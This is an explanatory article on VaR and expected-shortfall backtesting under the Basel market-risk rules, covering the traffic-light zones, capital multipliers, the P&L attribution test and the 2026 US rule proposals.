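# Value-at-Risk Backtesting and the Basel Traffic-Light Approach

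## Value-at-risk and why regulators accept banks' own risk models

Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, such as one day in a hundred. Banks with large trading operations compute it daily, and since the late 1990s international rules have let them use it to work out part of the capital that regulators require them to hold. Backtesting checks a bank's model by comparing its past forecasts with what then happened. The version in use comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and bank supervisors that writes international capital standards. Under its 1996 scheme, commonly called the traffic-light approach, the supervisor counts the days in the past year on which the loss was larger than the forecast, places the count in a green, yellow or red zone, and can raise the capital requirement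 of a bank whose count is too high.

### The trading book and its capital

A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' equity and retained earnings. Losses reduce it first, so depositors and other lenders lose nothing until it is gone. The first international accord on bank capital, in 1988, dealt with credit risk, the danger that borrowers fail to repay. It did not cover losses from changes in market prices. A government bond can lose a tenth of its value when interest rates rise, even if the government makes every payment, and a bank that planned to sell the bond next week has then lost money.

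Positions of this sort make up the trading book. The Basel Committee's *Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) defines it as the instruments a bank holds for short-term resale or to profit from short-term price changes, along with positions from market making (standing ready to buy and sell for customers) and the hedges of all these. A mortgage that the bank means to keep for 25 years belongs to the banking book instead. The bank marks its trading book to market, revaluing every position at current prices, so a fall in prices shows up immediately as a loss. The Committee calls the risk of such losses market risk. According to its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), the new charge was meant to provide an explicit capital cushion against this risk.

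The right size for the capital cushion depends on how much the trading book could lose, and VaR is one way to estimate that.

### Value-at-risk

Let L be the loss on a portfolio over some period, with a gain counting as a negative loss, and let α be the confidence level. Then

VaR(α) = the smallest amount ℓ for which P(L > ℓ) ≤ 1 − α

A portfolio's value-at-risk (VaR) at a 99% confidence level is the loss it has a 1% chance of exceeding over a given holding period. Its one-day and ten-day VaR are therefore different numbers.

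Suppose a portfolio's daily results follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10 million. The 99th percentile of a normal distribution lies 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, so the one-day 99% VaR is about $23.3 million. If the model is right, the bank should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year.

Real portfolios contain thousands of positions, and the bank has to estimate the distribution of their gains and losses. One common method is historical simulation. The bank takes the changes in market prices and rates on each of, say, the last 500 trading days and calculates what today's portfolio would have gained or lost if each day's changes had happened again. The 99% VaR is about the fifth-largest loss among these 500 hypothetical results. The method doesn't assume that results are normally distributed, and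 it reflects how different markets moved together over those 500 days. But if those days were calm, the VaR is low, even if markets were violent before then.

Banks have two other standard methods. The variance-covariance method combines the portfolio's sensitivity to each price with estimated volatilities and correlations. Monte Carlo simulation revalues the portfolio under many randomly drawn scenarios. The Committee has never required banks to use a particular method.

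### Expected shortfall

VaR marks the point at which the worst days begin and gives no information about how bad they get. Expected shortfall does. It is the average loss on the worst days, for instance the worst 2.5% of them:

ES(α) = the average of VaR(u) over all levels u from α to 1

For a normal distribution with mean zero, expected shortfall is σ × φ(z) / (1 − α), where σ is the standard deviation, φ the normal density and z the percentile point. At 97.5%, z is 1.96 and φ(z) is 0.0584, so expected shortfall is about 2.34 standard deviations. For the portfolio above, that is $23.4 million, almost the same as the 99% VaR of $23.3 million.

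The two measures give different results when losses have fat tails, meaning that extreme losses occur more often than a normal distribution implies. The table compares the original portfolio with three others. The second portfolio has the same standard deviation as the original but follows a fat-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. The last two behave like the original except that on one day in 200, at random, they suffer a single very large loss, roughly as a seller of disaster insurance would.

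| Daily results | 99% VaR | 97.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation $10 million | $23.3 million | $23.4 million |
| Student's t, same standard deviation | $26.2 million | $29.1 million |
| Normal, but a $200 million loss one day in 200 | $25.7 million | about $59 million |
| Normal, but a $400 million loss one day in 200 | $25.7 million | about $99 million |

Doubling the rare loss from $200 million to $400 million does not change VaR, because the loss occurs on only 0.5% of days and 99% VaR does not depend on the size of losses on the worst 1% of days. A trader under a VaR limit could therefore double the bet without using more of the limit.

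### From a fixed formula to the bank's own model

In April 1993 the Committee initially proposed a standardised approach, in which the regulator sets the formula instead of relying on banks' own models. The capital charge on each position is a set percentage of its value. In the 1996 version, for example, the charge for risks specific to a bond's issuer ranged from zero for government debt to 8% for the weakest category. The formula then adds the charges for interest rates, equities, currencies and commodities.

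Banks objected, and the Committee summarised their complaints two years later in *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* (1995). The banks said a fixed formula gave them no reason to improve their risk management, because the most accurate techniques earned no recognition. They also said that it gave too little credit for diversification, and that it fitted poorly with their existing systems, so they would have to measure the same risk twice.

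In the second half of 1994, the Committee gave fifteen banks in the major financial centres an identical portfolio of about 350 positions and asked each for a ten-day 99% VaR as of the same date. The answers varied widely. After the Committee allowed for misread positions and differences in how the banks handled options, slightly more than half fell within a fairly close range, and the rest remained scattered. Some banks estimated volatility from a few months of prices and others from several years. Some added up the risks of different markets, while others allowed them to partly offset each other.

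This result reassured the Committee enough to go ahead, though it could also be read as a warning, since fifteen competent banks with no capital at stake could not agree on the risk of one portfolio. In response, the Committee fixed some of the parameters and left the modelling to the banks. Its April 1995 proposal accepted banks' own models as an alternative to the formula. *Landmark development*, a commentary on the trade site risk.net, later called that month a watershed in banking supervision and a dramatic departure from the 1993 plan. The final amendment followed in January 1996, and banks had to comply by the end of 1997.

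The rules for banks' own models became known as the internal models approach, which a bank can use only with its supervisor's explicit approval. The 1996 version required banks to compute VaR daily at the 99% level, over a ten-day holding period, from at least a year of price history. The ten-day period allowed for illiquid markets, in which a bank may not be able to sell a losing position quickly. Most banks modelled one-day moves, so the Committee let them multiply a one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which is correct if daily results are independent and equally variable. For the portfolio with a daily standard deviation of $10 million, this gives a ten-day VaR of about $73.6 million.

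Required capital was then

Capital = the greater of (yesterday's VaR) and (m × the average VaR of the last 60 business days)

where m, the capital multiplier, is at least 3. If the portfolio's VaR stays steady, the bank needs about $221 million. Yesterday's VaR matters only when it is more than m times the recent average, which takes a very sudden jump in risk. Most of the time the bank holds a multiple of a slow-moving average, and it gains little from trimming its positions just before a reporting date.

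Banks objected to the factor of 3. Some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier, and others that a high multiplier would remove the incentive to use models at all. The Basel Committee kept it, and its 1996 overview gave two kinds of reason. First, a ten-day loss estimate has to be turned into a cushion against losses that build up over a long bad period. Second, the models have known weaknesses: market returns have fat tails, volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, end-of-day positions omit the risk taken during the day, the models do not capture exceptional events, and the pricing of complex instruments relies on simplifications. The multiplier is therefore partly a charge for model error, with the same minimum for every bank.

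### What changed after 2008

During the financial crisis, losses in most banks' trading books were significantly higher than the minimum capital, the Basel Committee wrote in its *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2011, first issued in July 2009). One cause was illiquid credit products whose risk VaR did not reflect, and the Committee added separate capital charges for those. Another was the price history used to estimate VaR. The Committee had pointed out in 1995 that a short history could produce a very low measure of risk if it coincided with an unusually long stable period.

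Stressed VaR was the remedy. The bank keeps today's portfolio but feeds the model with prices from a continuous twelve-month period of severe stress, such as 2007–08, and adds the result to the old requirement:

Capital = max(VaR, m₁ × 60-day average VaR) + max(stressed VaR, m₂ × 60-day average stressed VaR)

with m₁ and m₂ both at least 3. If a portfolio's stressed VaR is twice its ordinary VaR, this triples the charge. Backtesting results could raise both multipliers, but only ordinary VaR went through the backtest. That was unavoidable, since stressed VaR answers a question about a hypothetical bad year and makes no forecast for tomorrow that tomorrow's result could contradict.

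The Committee went further in May 2012, proposing in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* to replace VaR with expected shortfall. It confirmed the change in the standard of January 2016 and kept it in the revised *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* of January 2019. In its summary of the 2019 rules, the Committee says expected shortfall makes up for VaR's failure to capture extreme losses, the weakness shown in the last two rows of the table. The chapter titled *Internal models approach* sets the level at 97.5% and requires banks to calibrate the measure to the worst twelve months for their portfolio in a record going back at least to 2007. It also sets longer holding periods for whatever is harder to sell, from ten days for the share prices of large companies to 120 for the volatility of credit spreads. Historical simulation remains an acceptable method. A trading desk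 without approval for the internal models approach falls back on the standardised approach.

Supervisors still use VaR after the switch to expected shortfall because expected shortfall is harder to test against results. They count exceptions, the days on which the loss was larger than the VaR forecast.

### The bargain and its weak point

The argument for letting banks use their own risk models is that a bank knows its positions, and how their prices respond to markets, better than any supervisor can. A fixed formula also cannot keep up with a trading book that changes by the hour. A model based on the bank's current positions should tie capital more closely to risk.

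But a bank that calculates its own VaR has an incentive to keep it low, because a lower VaR reduces required capital, which banks regard as expensive funding. Suppose the bank in the example uses a model whose "99%" figure is really the 97th percentile. Its VaR falls from $23.3 million to $18.8 million, and its required capital from $221 million to about $178 million. This could happen without dishonesty if the bank used a calmer stretch of price history or a more favorable correlation assumption. The 1994 test had shown how much room there was for honest disagreement. On 97 days out of 100, the loss would stay within both forecasts, so the results would not distinguish the two models.

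The Basel Committee's first safeguard was a set of conditions on how a bank runs its model. The risk control unit must be independent of the traders and report to senior management, and outside auditors or supervisors must be able to inspect the formulae and data. In 1996 the Committee also required banks to integrate the model closely into their daily risk management, which makes understating risk more awkward because the bank's own managers then use the same wrong number. To prevent cherry-picking, the Committee ordinarily barred banks that had adopted a model from returning to the standardised approach when that became cheaper.

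All of these govern the process, but a well-run process can still produce a risk estimate that is too low. To check the estimate itself, the Basel Committee turned to backtesting, which many banks already did for their own purposes. In its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), the Committee called backtesting the best opportunity to build suitable incentives into the internal models approach. It conceded that the signal was imperfect but preferred it to a purely judgemental standard or one without incentives. The framework adds between 0 and 1 to the capital multiplier, depending on the number of exceptions. For the $10 million portfolio, a bad enough record would raise the requirement from $221 million to about $294 million.

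## Which daily result the model is tested against

A high count of exceptions raises a bank's capital requirement, so it matters which loss the bank compares with the forecast. At the close of trading on Monday, the bank runs its model on its current positions and records a one-day 99% VaR for Tuesday. For the portfolio with a daily standard deviation of $10 million, that is $23.3 million. On Tuesday evening the bank works out the day's result, and Tuesday is an exception if the bank lost more than $23.3 million. The bank then runs the model on Tuesday's closing positions to get the forecast for Wednesday.

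Under the Basel Committee's 1996 framework, banks count their exceptions every quarter over the most recent twelve months, about 250 trading days, so each exception stays in the count for a year.

The "day's result" is hard to define because traders keep buying and selling after Monday's close, and the bank earns fees while they do.

### Why the forecast covers one day

The 1996 capital formula used a ten-day VaR, but the backtest has always used one-day forecasts. A ten-day forecast made on Monday assumes that the bank keeps Monday's portfolio for all ten days. A large trading bank changes much of its book in that time, so part of any ten-day loss would come from positions that didn't exist when the bank made the forecast. Comparing that loss with the forecast "would probably not be a meaningful exercise", according to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.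 A ten-day backtest would also have little data, because a year has only 25 separate ten-day periods, and an accurate 99% model would produce one exception every four years on average.

Because of this choice, the backtest never checks the step from one-day to ten-day VaR. The shortcut of multiplying by the square root of ten assumes that daily results are independent. Suppose instead that each day's result has a correlation of 0.1 with the next, so losses are slightly more likely to follow losses. The daily standard deviation is still $10 million and the loss still exceeds $23.3 million on 1% of days, so the exception count looks right. But losses build up faster over ten days, and the true ten-day VaR is about $80.5 million, while the shortcut gives $73.6 million. With a capital multiplier of 3, the capital requirement is about $21 million too low.

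The gap between the tested figure and the capital figure has grown since then. Capital now depends on expected shortfall in a stressed year, with holding periods of up to 120 days. The Basel Committee still bases the backtest on a one-day 99% VaR, and the bank must calibrate that VaR for an individual trading desk to the latest twelve months, weighting every day equally. The backtest can therefore detect faults in the model's positions, risk factors and pricing, which feed both figures, but not in the stress calibration or the long holding periods.

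### Fees, intraday trading and new deals

Even a one-day result can include gains and losses from intraday trading, which the model does not forecast. Suppose Monday's positions lose $15 million on Tuesday, and at noon a trader adds to a falling position and loses another $10 million on the addition. The total loss of $25 million exceeds the forecast, although the $15 million loss on the portfolio the model covered does not. Intraday trading can also hide an exception. If Monday's positions would have lost $25 million by the close but the traders sold some of them early, the bank might lose only $15 million.

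Including fee income in the daily result nearly always hides exceptions, because fees are steady and positive. Suppose a bank has a 99% VaR of $23.3 million and earns $3 million in fees every day. Its loss then exceeds the VaR only when its positions lose more than $26.3 million, which happens on about 0.43% of days. The distortion is worse when the model is bad. A model whose "99%" figure is really the 97th percentile, $18.8 million, should produce 7.5 exceptions in 250 days, enough to put the bank in the amber zone. With fees included, it produces about 3.7 on average, so it would look accurate in most years.

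New deals can also distort the daily result. A bank that sells a complicated derivative to a client usually charges more than the value it calculates with its pricing model, and the difference can appear as a profit on the day of the sale. That profit offsets any loss on the portfolio used to calculate VaR, even though it didn't come from that portfolio.

Before the 1996 framework, some argued that a bank should test its model against actual results, because those include the losses it has to absorb. Others suggested subtracting the average daily result from each day's figure, a crude way of removing steady fees. The Basel Committee saw value in testing against results both with and without the day's trading. In 1996 it only urged banks to develop the ability to do both and let national supervisors choose which to emphasise, but it now requires both tests.

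### Three results for the same day

The current rules define three figures. Actual profit and loss is the day's trading result, including intraday trading and new deals but excluding fees and commissions. Hypothetical profit and loss is what the bank would have made or lost if it had kept the previous day's closing positions and revalued them at today's prices. The bank must calculate both with the pricing models behind its reported daily results. Risk-theoretical profit and loss covers the same unchanged positions, priced with the risk model's valuation engine. That engine is often simpler than the traders' and may leave out some risk factors, which are the market prices and rates that determine a position's value.

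Suppose a desk holds $100 million of one company's bonds, whose price falls by about 5% for each percentage point their yield rises. The desk has sold government bonds short to cancel the effect of general interest rates. On Tuesday government yields rise by 0.10 percentage points, and the company's credit spread, the extra yield investors demand from it, rises by 0.20 points. The bonds lose $1.5 million and the hedge gains $0.5 million, so the hypothetical result is a loss of $1 million.

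The bank's risk model has no separate risk factor for this company. It uses an index of spreads for the whole industry, which rose by only 0.12 points, so the risk-theoretical result is a loss of $0.6 million. The traders sold some of the bonds early in the day and avoided $0.3 million of the loss. The desk also earned $0.1 million in commissions, which the bank leaves out.

| Result for Tuesday | Amount | Why it differs from the hypothetical result |
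|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | –$1.0 million | |
| Actual | –$0.7 million | Traders sold some bonds during the day |
| Risk-theoretical | –$0.6 million | The risk model uses an industry index for the company's spread |

If the desk's VaR for Tuesday was $0.9 million, the hypothetical loss is an exception and the actual loss isn't. The Basel Committee has the bank count hypothetical and actual exceptions separately and use the larger count. A bank with three hypothetical exceptions and five actual ones has a count of five, even if all eight fell on different days.

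Too many hypothetical exceptions suggest that the model gets the risk of the closing positions wrong. If only the count of actual exceptions is high, the model may be sound and the traders may be taking risks during the day that no end-of-day model covers. Supervisors still have reason to ask questions, because the bank needs capital for those risks too.

Accounting practice can also affect the number of exceptions counted against the actual result. Banks adjust the value of some positions for market risks that the quoted price doesn't reflect, and they don't always update these adjustments daily. The actual result must include all of the adjustments except those that the Committee specifically excludes, while the hypothetical result normally includes only those that the bank updates daily. Because the Committee doesn't let banks spread a change over several days, a bank that revises an adjustment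 once a month records the whole month's change on one day, and a large revision could cause an exception by itself.

If the bank can't produce either the profit and loss or the VaR for a day, that day counts as an exception. Without this rule, a bank would gain from a system failure on a bad day.

A bank may disregard an exception only if the loss was caused by a non-modellable risk factor, meaning one with too few real prices to support a model, and the separate capital charge the bank holds for that factor is larger than the whole loss. The supervisor can object. In the Committee's example, a desk with a VaR of €1 million loses €1.5 million. A charge of €0.8 million would more than cover the €0.5 million by which the loss exceeded VaR, but the exception still counts because the charge is smaller than the whole loss.

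Counting exceptions against either the actual or the hypothetical result cannot reveal an error that the forecast and the result share. The hypothetical result for a share that trades all day is based on market prices, but for a complex derivative that rarely trades, it is based on the bank's own pricing model. If that model understates how far the derivative's value falls when markets move, and the risk model has the same flaw, the VaR and the measured loss will both be too small and no exception will appear.

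### The profit and loss attribution test

Exception counts also ignore most of the data, because an accurate model produces only two or three exceptions a year. A low count can hide a gap in the model. Suppose a desk trades options, and its risk model leaves out changes in implied volatility, the expected size of price swings built into option prices. If the bank calculates VaR from a turbulent year, the figure may be high enough to cover the omission, and a calm year will then pass without an exception. When the turbulent year drops out of the price history, VaR falls, and losses from changes in implied volatility can exceed it.

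The Basel Committee added the profit and loss attribution test to find such faults. For each trading desk, the bank compares the risk-theoretical result with the hypothetical result over the last 250 days. The test checks whether the risk model, given the day's actual market moves, produces roughly the same result as the desk's own pricing. It does not use VaR. The five days below illustrate the test's two metrics. Day 1 is the bond desk's Tuesday, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

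| Day | Hypothetical | Risk-theoretical | Rank, hypothetical | Rank, risk-theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | –1.0 | –0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | –0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | –0.2 | 3 | 2 |

The Spearman rank correlation measures whether the two series put the days in the same order, from the worst result to the best. The bank replaces each amount with its rank and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. When no two results are equal, this is the same as

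Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a day's two ranks and n is the number of days. Here the ranks differ by one on days 4 and 5 and agree otherwise, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance compares the distributions of the hypothetical and risk-theoretical results, regardless of which day produced which result. For any amount x, the bank calculates the share of days on which the hypothetical result was x or lower, and the same share for the risk-theoretical result. The distance is the largest gap between the two shares at any x. The hypothetical result was 0.1 or lower on two days out of five, and the risk-theoretical result on three, so the gap at x = 0.1 is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. No other value of x gives a larger gap.

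A gap of 0.2 means little over five days because it is the smallest gap possible. Over 250 days, each day counts for 0.004, so a gap of 0.2 would mean a difference of 50 days, and the Committee's thresholds are much tighter than that.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | Consequence for the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80, and | below 0.09 | Keeps its model |
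| Amber | anything between green and red | anything between green and red | Keeps its model, with a capital surcharge |
| Red | below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | Moves to the standardised approach |

A distance below 0.09 means a gap of at most 22 days, and the red zone starts at a gap of 31 days. A desk in the red zone can use its model again only after it reaches the green zone and has a satisfactory record of exceptions for the past twelve months.

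The Spearman correlation and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance detect different faults. If a risk model always gives half the true gain or loss, the ranks agree perfectly and the Spearman correlation is 1. But the risk-theoretical results are too close to zero, and if the true results are normally distributed, the distance is about 0.16, which is in the red zone. If the risk model's results instead have the right distribution but no connection with what happened on each day, the distance will usually be small and the Spearman correlation will be close to zero.

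The attribution test also misses some faults that exception counts find. A risk model that gives 70% of the true gain or loss every day has a perfect rank correlation and a distance of about 0.085 before chance variation, near the border between green and amber. But its VaR would be 30% too low, which would produce about 13 exceptions a year, above the desk limit of 12. A model that prices everything perfectly but takes its VaR from a calm stretch of history would always pass the attribution test, and only exceptions could reveal the problem.

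### Why well-hedged desks can fail

Banks complain that the attribution test, introduced by the fundamental review of the trading book (FRTB), is hardest on desks that have hedged away most of their risk. According to the *Risk.net* article *Why FRTB model test loves volatility, but hates hedges*, desks pass more easily if price swings are large or they are poorly hedged.

The cause is the size of the errors relative to the size of the results. Suppose small differences in data and timing add random noise to a desk's risk-theoretical result, with a standard deviation of $0.5 million. If S is the standard deviation of the hypothetical result and N that of the noise, the ordinary correlation between the two results is

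S / √(S² + N²)

Suppose the model's daily profit and loss differs from the desk's hypothetical profit and loss by an independent error with a standard deviation of $0.5 million. For an unhedged desk with a daily standard deviation of $10 million, the ordinary correlation between the two is 0.999, and the Spearman correlation is almost as high. If the desk hedges until its standard deviation is only $0.5 million, the ordinary correlation falls to 0.71. For normally distributed results, that corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.69, which is in the red zone. The desk can then no longer use the model to calculate its capital requirement, although its standard deviation has fallen by 95% and the model's error in dollars hasn't changed.

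A desk that fails the test moves to the standardised approach. The American agencies that proposed new rules in 2026 expect this approach to produce higher capital requirements than banks' own models in most cases. A desk that fails because it hedged can therefore face a higher requirement than it did before hedging. A manager who wanted to keep the model could leave some risk unhedged.

The Basel Committee has answered part of the complaint by letting a bank replace the market data behind the risk-theoretical result with the data behind the hypothetical result, if the two differ only in their provider, their timing or the way the bank transforms them. For instance, if a risk department in London takes prices at a different hour from a trading desk in Tokyo, the bank may use the same hour for both. It must document and justify each replacement to its supervisor, and show the risk-theoretical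 result without it. The bank may not adjust either result for the noise that remains because two systems calculated them at different times, or change the hypothetical result to match the risk model.

Another argument for the test is one of principle. A hedged desk's remaining risk consists of the small differences between its positions and their hedges, so a risk model that can't track those differences from day to day has no sound basis for a VaR on that desk, however small the amounts. I think this argument holds when the model is missing a risk factor, but not when the mismatch is random noise.

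 The two metrics can't separate these cases, because a missing risk factor and a noisy data feed lower the correlation in the same way.

Chance adds to the difficulty because 250 days is a small sample. If a desk's true Spearman correlation is 0.72, which is in the amber zone, its measured correlation will fall below 0.70 more than a quarter of the time. *Risk.net* reported in *P&L test in FRTB may not work* that three researchers from ANZ Bank and the University of Melbourne doubted the test could ever work as intended, and it named small data sets as one of the problems. Pogliani, Paganini and Rata propose an alternative framework in the journal article *The implicit constraints of Fundamental Review of the Trading Book profit-and-loss-attribution testing*.

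According to *The P&L attribution mess*, a late change to the text left the January 2016 standard with conflicting instructions for the P&L attribution test. Banks claimed that one version of the test would be harder to pass and require more changes to their systems. Seven months later, regulators and lobbyists were still discussing which version applied.

### The 2026 rule changes and banks' choices

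In March 2026 the three American bank regulators proposed their version of the rules, which would replace VaR with expected shortfall in the models-based capital measure (Federal Reserve, 2026). According to the OCC bulletin *Regulatory Capital* (2026), the rules would apply to the largest and most international banks, and to any other bank whose trading assets and liabilities together reach $5 billion or exceed 10% of its total assets. The standardised approach would serve as the fallback.

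For the first three years, a poor result on the attribution test would have no automatic consequences, even in the red zone, according to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a client memo from the law firm Simpson Thacher. After that, a desk with a red result would have to stop using its model, and a desk with an amber result would lose part of the capital saving from using one. Backtesting would have no such grace period, so a desk with too many exceptions would move to the standardised approach immediately after the quarterly review.

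The proposal also drops the Spearman correlation, according to *Regulators reassessing the FRTB internal models approach*, a paper from the financial data company LSEG. Simpson Thacher's description fits this, since it mentions only a comparison of distributions. The change would remove most of the hedged desk's problem. In the example above, the noise gives a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of about 0.083, which is in the green zone before allowing for chance variation.

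But the remaining metric is weak by itself. The Basel Committee attaches a probability of 0.264 to its green threshold, which means that two unrelated sets of 250 results from the same distribution would be at least that far apart 26.4% of the time by chance. A risk model whose daily results had the right distribution but no connection with the desk's real results would therefore land in the green zone about 74% of the time. That is an extreme case, but milder versions of the same fault would also become harder to catch.

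ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, called the proposal a constructive step forward in several respects in a joint comment with two other industry bodies. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that it would increase reliance on internal models and weaken safeguards that regulators adopted after such models failed in the financial crisis. Better Markets also criticises reductions in market risk capital. Simpson Thacher reports that capital requirements for trading-related activities should rise by 9.2% compared with current rules, so those reductions are presumably relative to the Basel standard.

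The comment period closed on June 18, 2026. In *The Basel endgame*, the software vendor ActiveViam expected final rules in the fourth quarter of 2026 and implementation in 2027. Better Markets expected the rules to take effect in 2028 or, more likely, later.

Other authorities have also moved towards easing the initial requirements. A British consultation in June 2026 proposed extending the monitoring period for the attribution test from one year to three, and the European Union has turned to temporary measures for 2027 to 2029.

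Some banks, including BMO in Canada and UBS in Switzerland, have decided against internal models altogether and chosen the standardised approach. A bank that uses internal models has to calculate three daily results for each desk and explain every exception. It also has to maintain the standardised calculation so that it can move any desk to that approach at short notice. The capital saving is uncertain, because a desk can lose its model through noise or bad luck and then needs a clean twelve-month record to get it back. If the desks that still qualify account for less than 10% of the bank's market risk capital, the whole bank loses the internal models approach under the Basel rules.

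## The three zones and the capital multiplier

A bank's quarterly count of exceptions determines its zone and its capital multiplier. The table lists the Basel Committee's 1996 multipliers, which applied to ten-day VaR, and its current ones, which apply to expected shortfall in a stressed year. The last column shows how likely an accurate model is to produce that many exceptions or fewer.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | 1996 multiplier | Current multiplier | Chance of this many or fewer |
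|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 8.11% |
| 1 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 28.58% |
| 2 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 54.32% |
| 3 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 75.81% |
| 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.22% |
| 5 | Amber | 3.40 | 1.70 | 95.88% |
| 6 | Amber | 3.50 | 1.76 | 98.63% |
| 7 | Amber | 3.65 | 1.83 | 99.60% |
| 8 | Amber | 3.75 | 1.88 | 99.89% |
| 9 | Amber | 3.85 | 1.92 | 99.97% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 99.99% (for ten) |

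For the portfolio with a daily standard deviation of $10 million, the 1996 multipliers require $221 million of capital with up to four exceptions, $250 million with five and $294 million with ten or more.

The current multipliers are almost exactly half the old ones, so the yellow and red zones still raise the multiplier by 13% to 33%. Supervisors can also raise the minimum of 1.5 for reasons unrelated to the backtest, such as weaknesses in how the bank runs its model.

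### Where the boundaries come from

An accurate 99% model has a 1% chance of an exception on any day. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

P(k) = 250! / (k! × (250 − k)!) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

The chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chances of one, two, three and four exceptions are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, so the chance of four or fewer is 89.2%. The chance of exactly five is 6.7%.

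The Basel Committee starts the amber zone at the first count of exceptions for which this running total reaches 95%, and the red zone at the first for which it reaches 99.99%. The total is below 95% at four exceptions and 95.88% at five, so amber starts at five. At nine it is 99.97%, still below 99.99%, so red starts at ten.

An accurate model falls outside the green zone by chance in 10.8% of years. The 95.88% cumulative probability covers years with up to five exceptions, but the amber zone starts at five. If it started at six, an accurate model would fall outside the green zone in only 4.1% of years. It reaches the red zone in about one year in 4,000.

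For a longer or shorter record, the Committee recalculates the binomial probabilities and applies the same two percentages. With 500 days, the amber zone would start at nine exceptions and the red zone at fifteen.

The Committee chose three zones over a simpler single pass mark because no cutoff on the number of exceptions would pass nearly all accurate models and also fail nearly all those inaccurate enough to matter. An accurate model and one with 97% coverage can both produce five exceptions in a year, and the amber zone covers results that could come from either.

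### Where the add-ons come from

Five exceptions in 250 days is 2% of days, which suggests a model with 98% coverage. The Basel Committee wanted the multiplier to rise enough to bring such a model back to the 99% standard. For a normal distribution, the 98th percentile is 2.05 standard deviations from the mean and the 99th is 2.33. The Committee's text gives the ratio as about 1.14, but it is 1.133 when calculated with more decimal places. A multiplier of 3 therefore has to rise by 3 × 0.133, or 0.40, which is the first add-on in the table.

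The same calculation works for the other counts, and the next table compares the results with the 1996 add-ons. The last column repeats the calculation for the fat-tailed distribution from earlier, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

| Exceptions | Coverage this suggests | 1996 add-on | Add-on needed, normal | Add-on needed, fat-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
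| 6 | 97.6% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.21 |
| 7 | 97.2% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 96.8% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.74 |
| 9 | 96.4% | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 96.0% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2.23 |

The Committee acknowledged that fat tails may require larger increases and wrote that this concern was an important factor in its choice of add-ons. However, the add-ons are nearly identical to the figures derived from a normal distribution, and three are slightly lower, so any real allowance for fat tails has to come from the base multiplier of 3.

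The calculation also treats the exception count as an exact measure of the model's true coverage. Because the count depends partly on chance, a bank with an accurate model can incur the add-on in an unlucky year, and a bank whose model has 97% coverage can avoid it in a lucky year.

### What happens in each zone

In the green zone, the backtest does not raise the capital requirement. In the amber zone, the supervisor presumes under the 1996 framework that the multiplier should rise, and the bank must show that its model is fundamentally sound to avoid the increase. The Committee added that it did not want to penalise banks solely for bad luck.

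A bank can support its case with separate backtests for each trading unit, which may show where a problem comes from, or with tests at other confidence levels. It must also document and explain every exception. The 1996 framework sorts the possible explanations into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Basic integrity of the model | An overseas office's positions reach the model incorrectly; a computer divides by 250 when it should divide by 225 | Apply the add-on, and have the bank review or correct the model |
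| Model could be more accurate | Too few maturity bands for interest rates; a missing credit spread | Apply the add-on if the bank has this problem more than others, and consider other incentives |
| Bad luck or unexpected markets | A one-in-a-hundred day; volatility or correlations that differ from the forecast | Expect some of these from any model |
| Intraday trading | A large, loss-making change in positions after the bank made the forecast | Consider the add-on |

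The categories matter because a serious fault may add few exceptions. If a bank divides by 250 instead of 225 when estimating variance, the variance will be 10% too low and the VaR about 5% too low. If results are normally distributed, the bank would average about 3.4 exceptions a year instead of 2.5 and would usually stay in the green zone.

The hardest explanation to judge is unexpected market movements. A bank with seven exceptions may argue that volatility was higher than its model predicted, but that is true of almost any bank with seven exceptions, including one whose model is too optimistic. Supervisors can look for supporting evidence, such as whether other banks had exceptions on the same days. Under the 1996 text, supervisors should also consider the size of the losses, since a loss far beyond VaR is more worrying than one that barely exceeds it.

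The current rules leave less room for this argument. According to the Basel Committee, the supervisor "will impose" a higher requirement in the amber zone, with the number of exceptions as a general guide to its size. The current backtesting chapters don't repeat the four categories, but the bank must still explain each exception.

In the red zone, the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty. Under the 1996 framework, the supervisor should automatically raise the multiplier from 3 to 4, start investigating, and require the bank to begin improving its model immediately.

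The Basel Committee allowed one exemption, for a major shift in market conditions, and only "under the most extraordinary circumstances". If market volatility doubles overnight and the model keeps using the old estimate, a loss of 2.33 old standard deviations is only 1.16 new ones, so the chance of an exception rises from 1% to about 12% a day. The bank would reach ten exceptions in roughly 80 trading days. Because they would all have the same cause, they would be weaker evidence against the model than ten separate failures, and the supervisor might only require the bank to update its volatility estimates as fast as it can.

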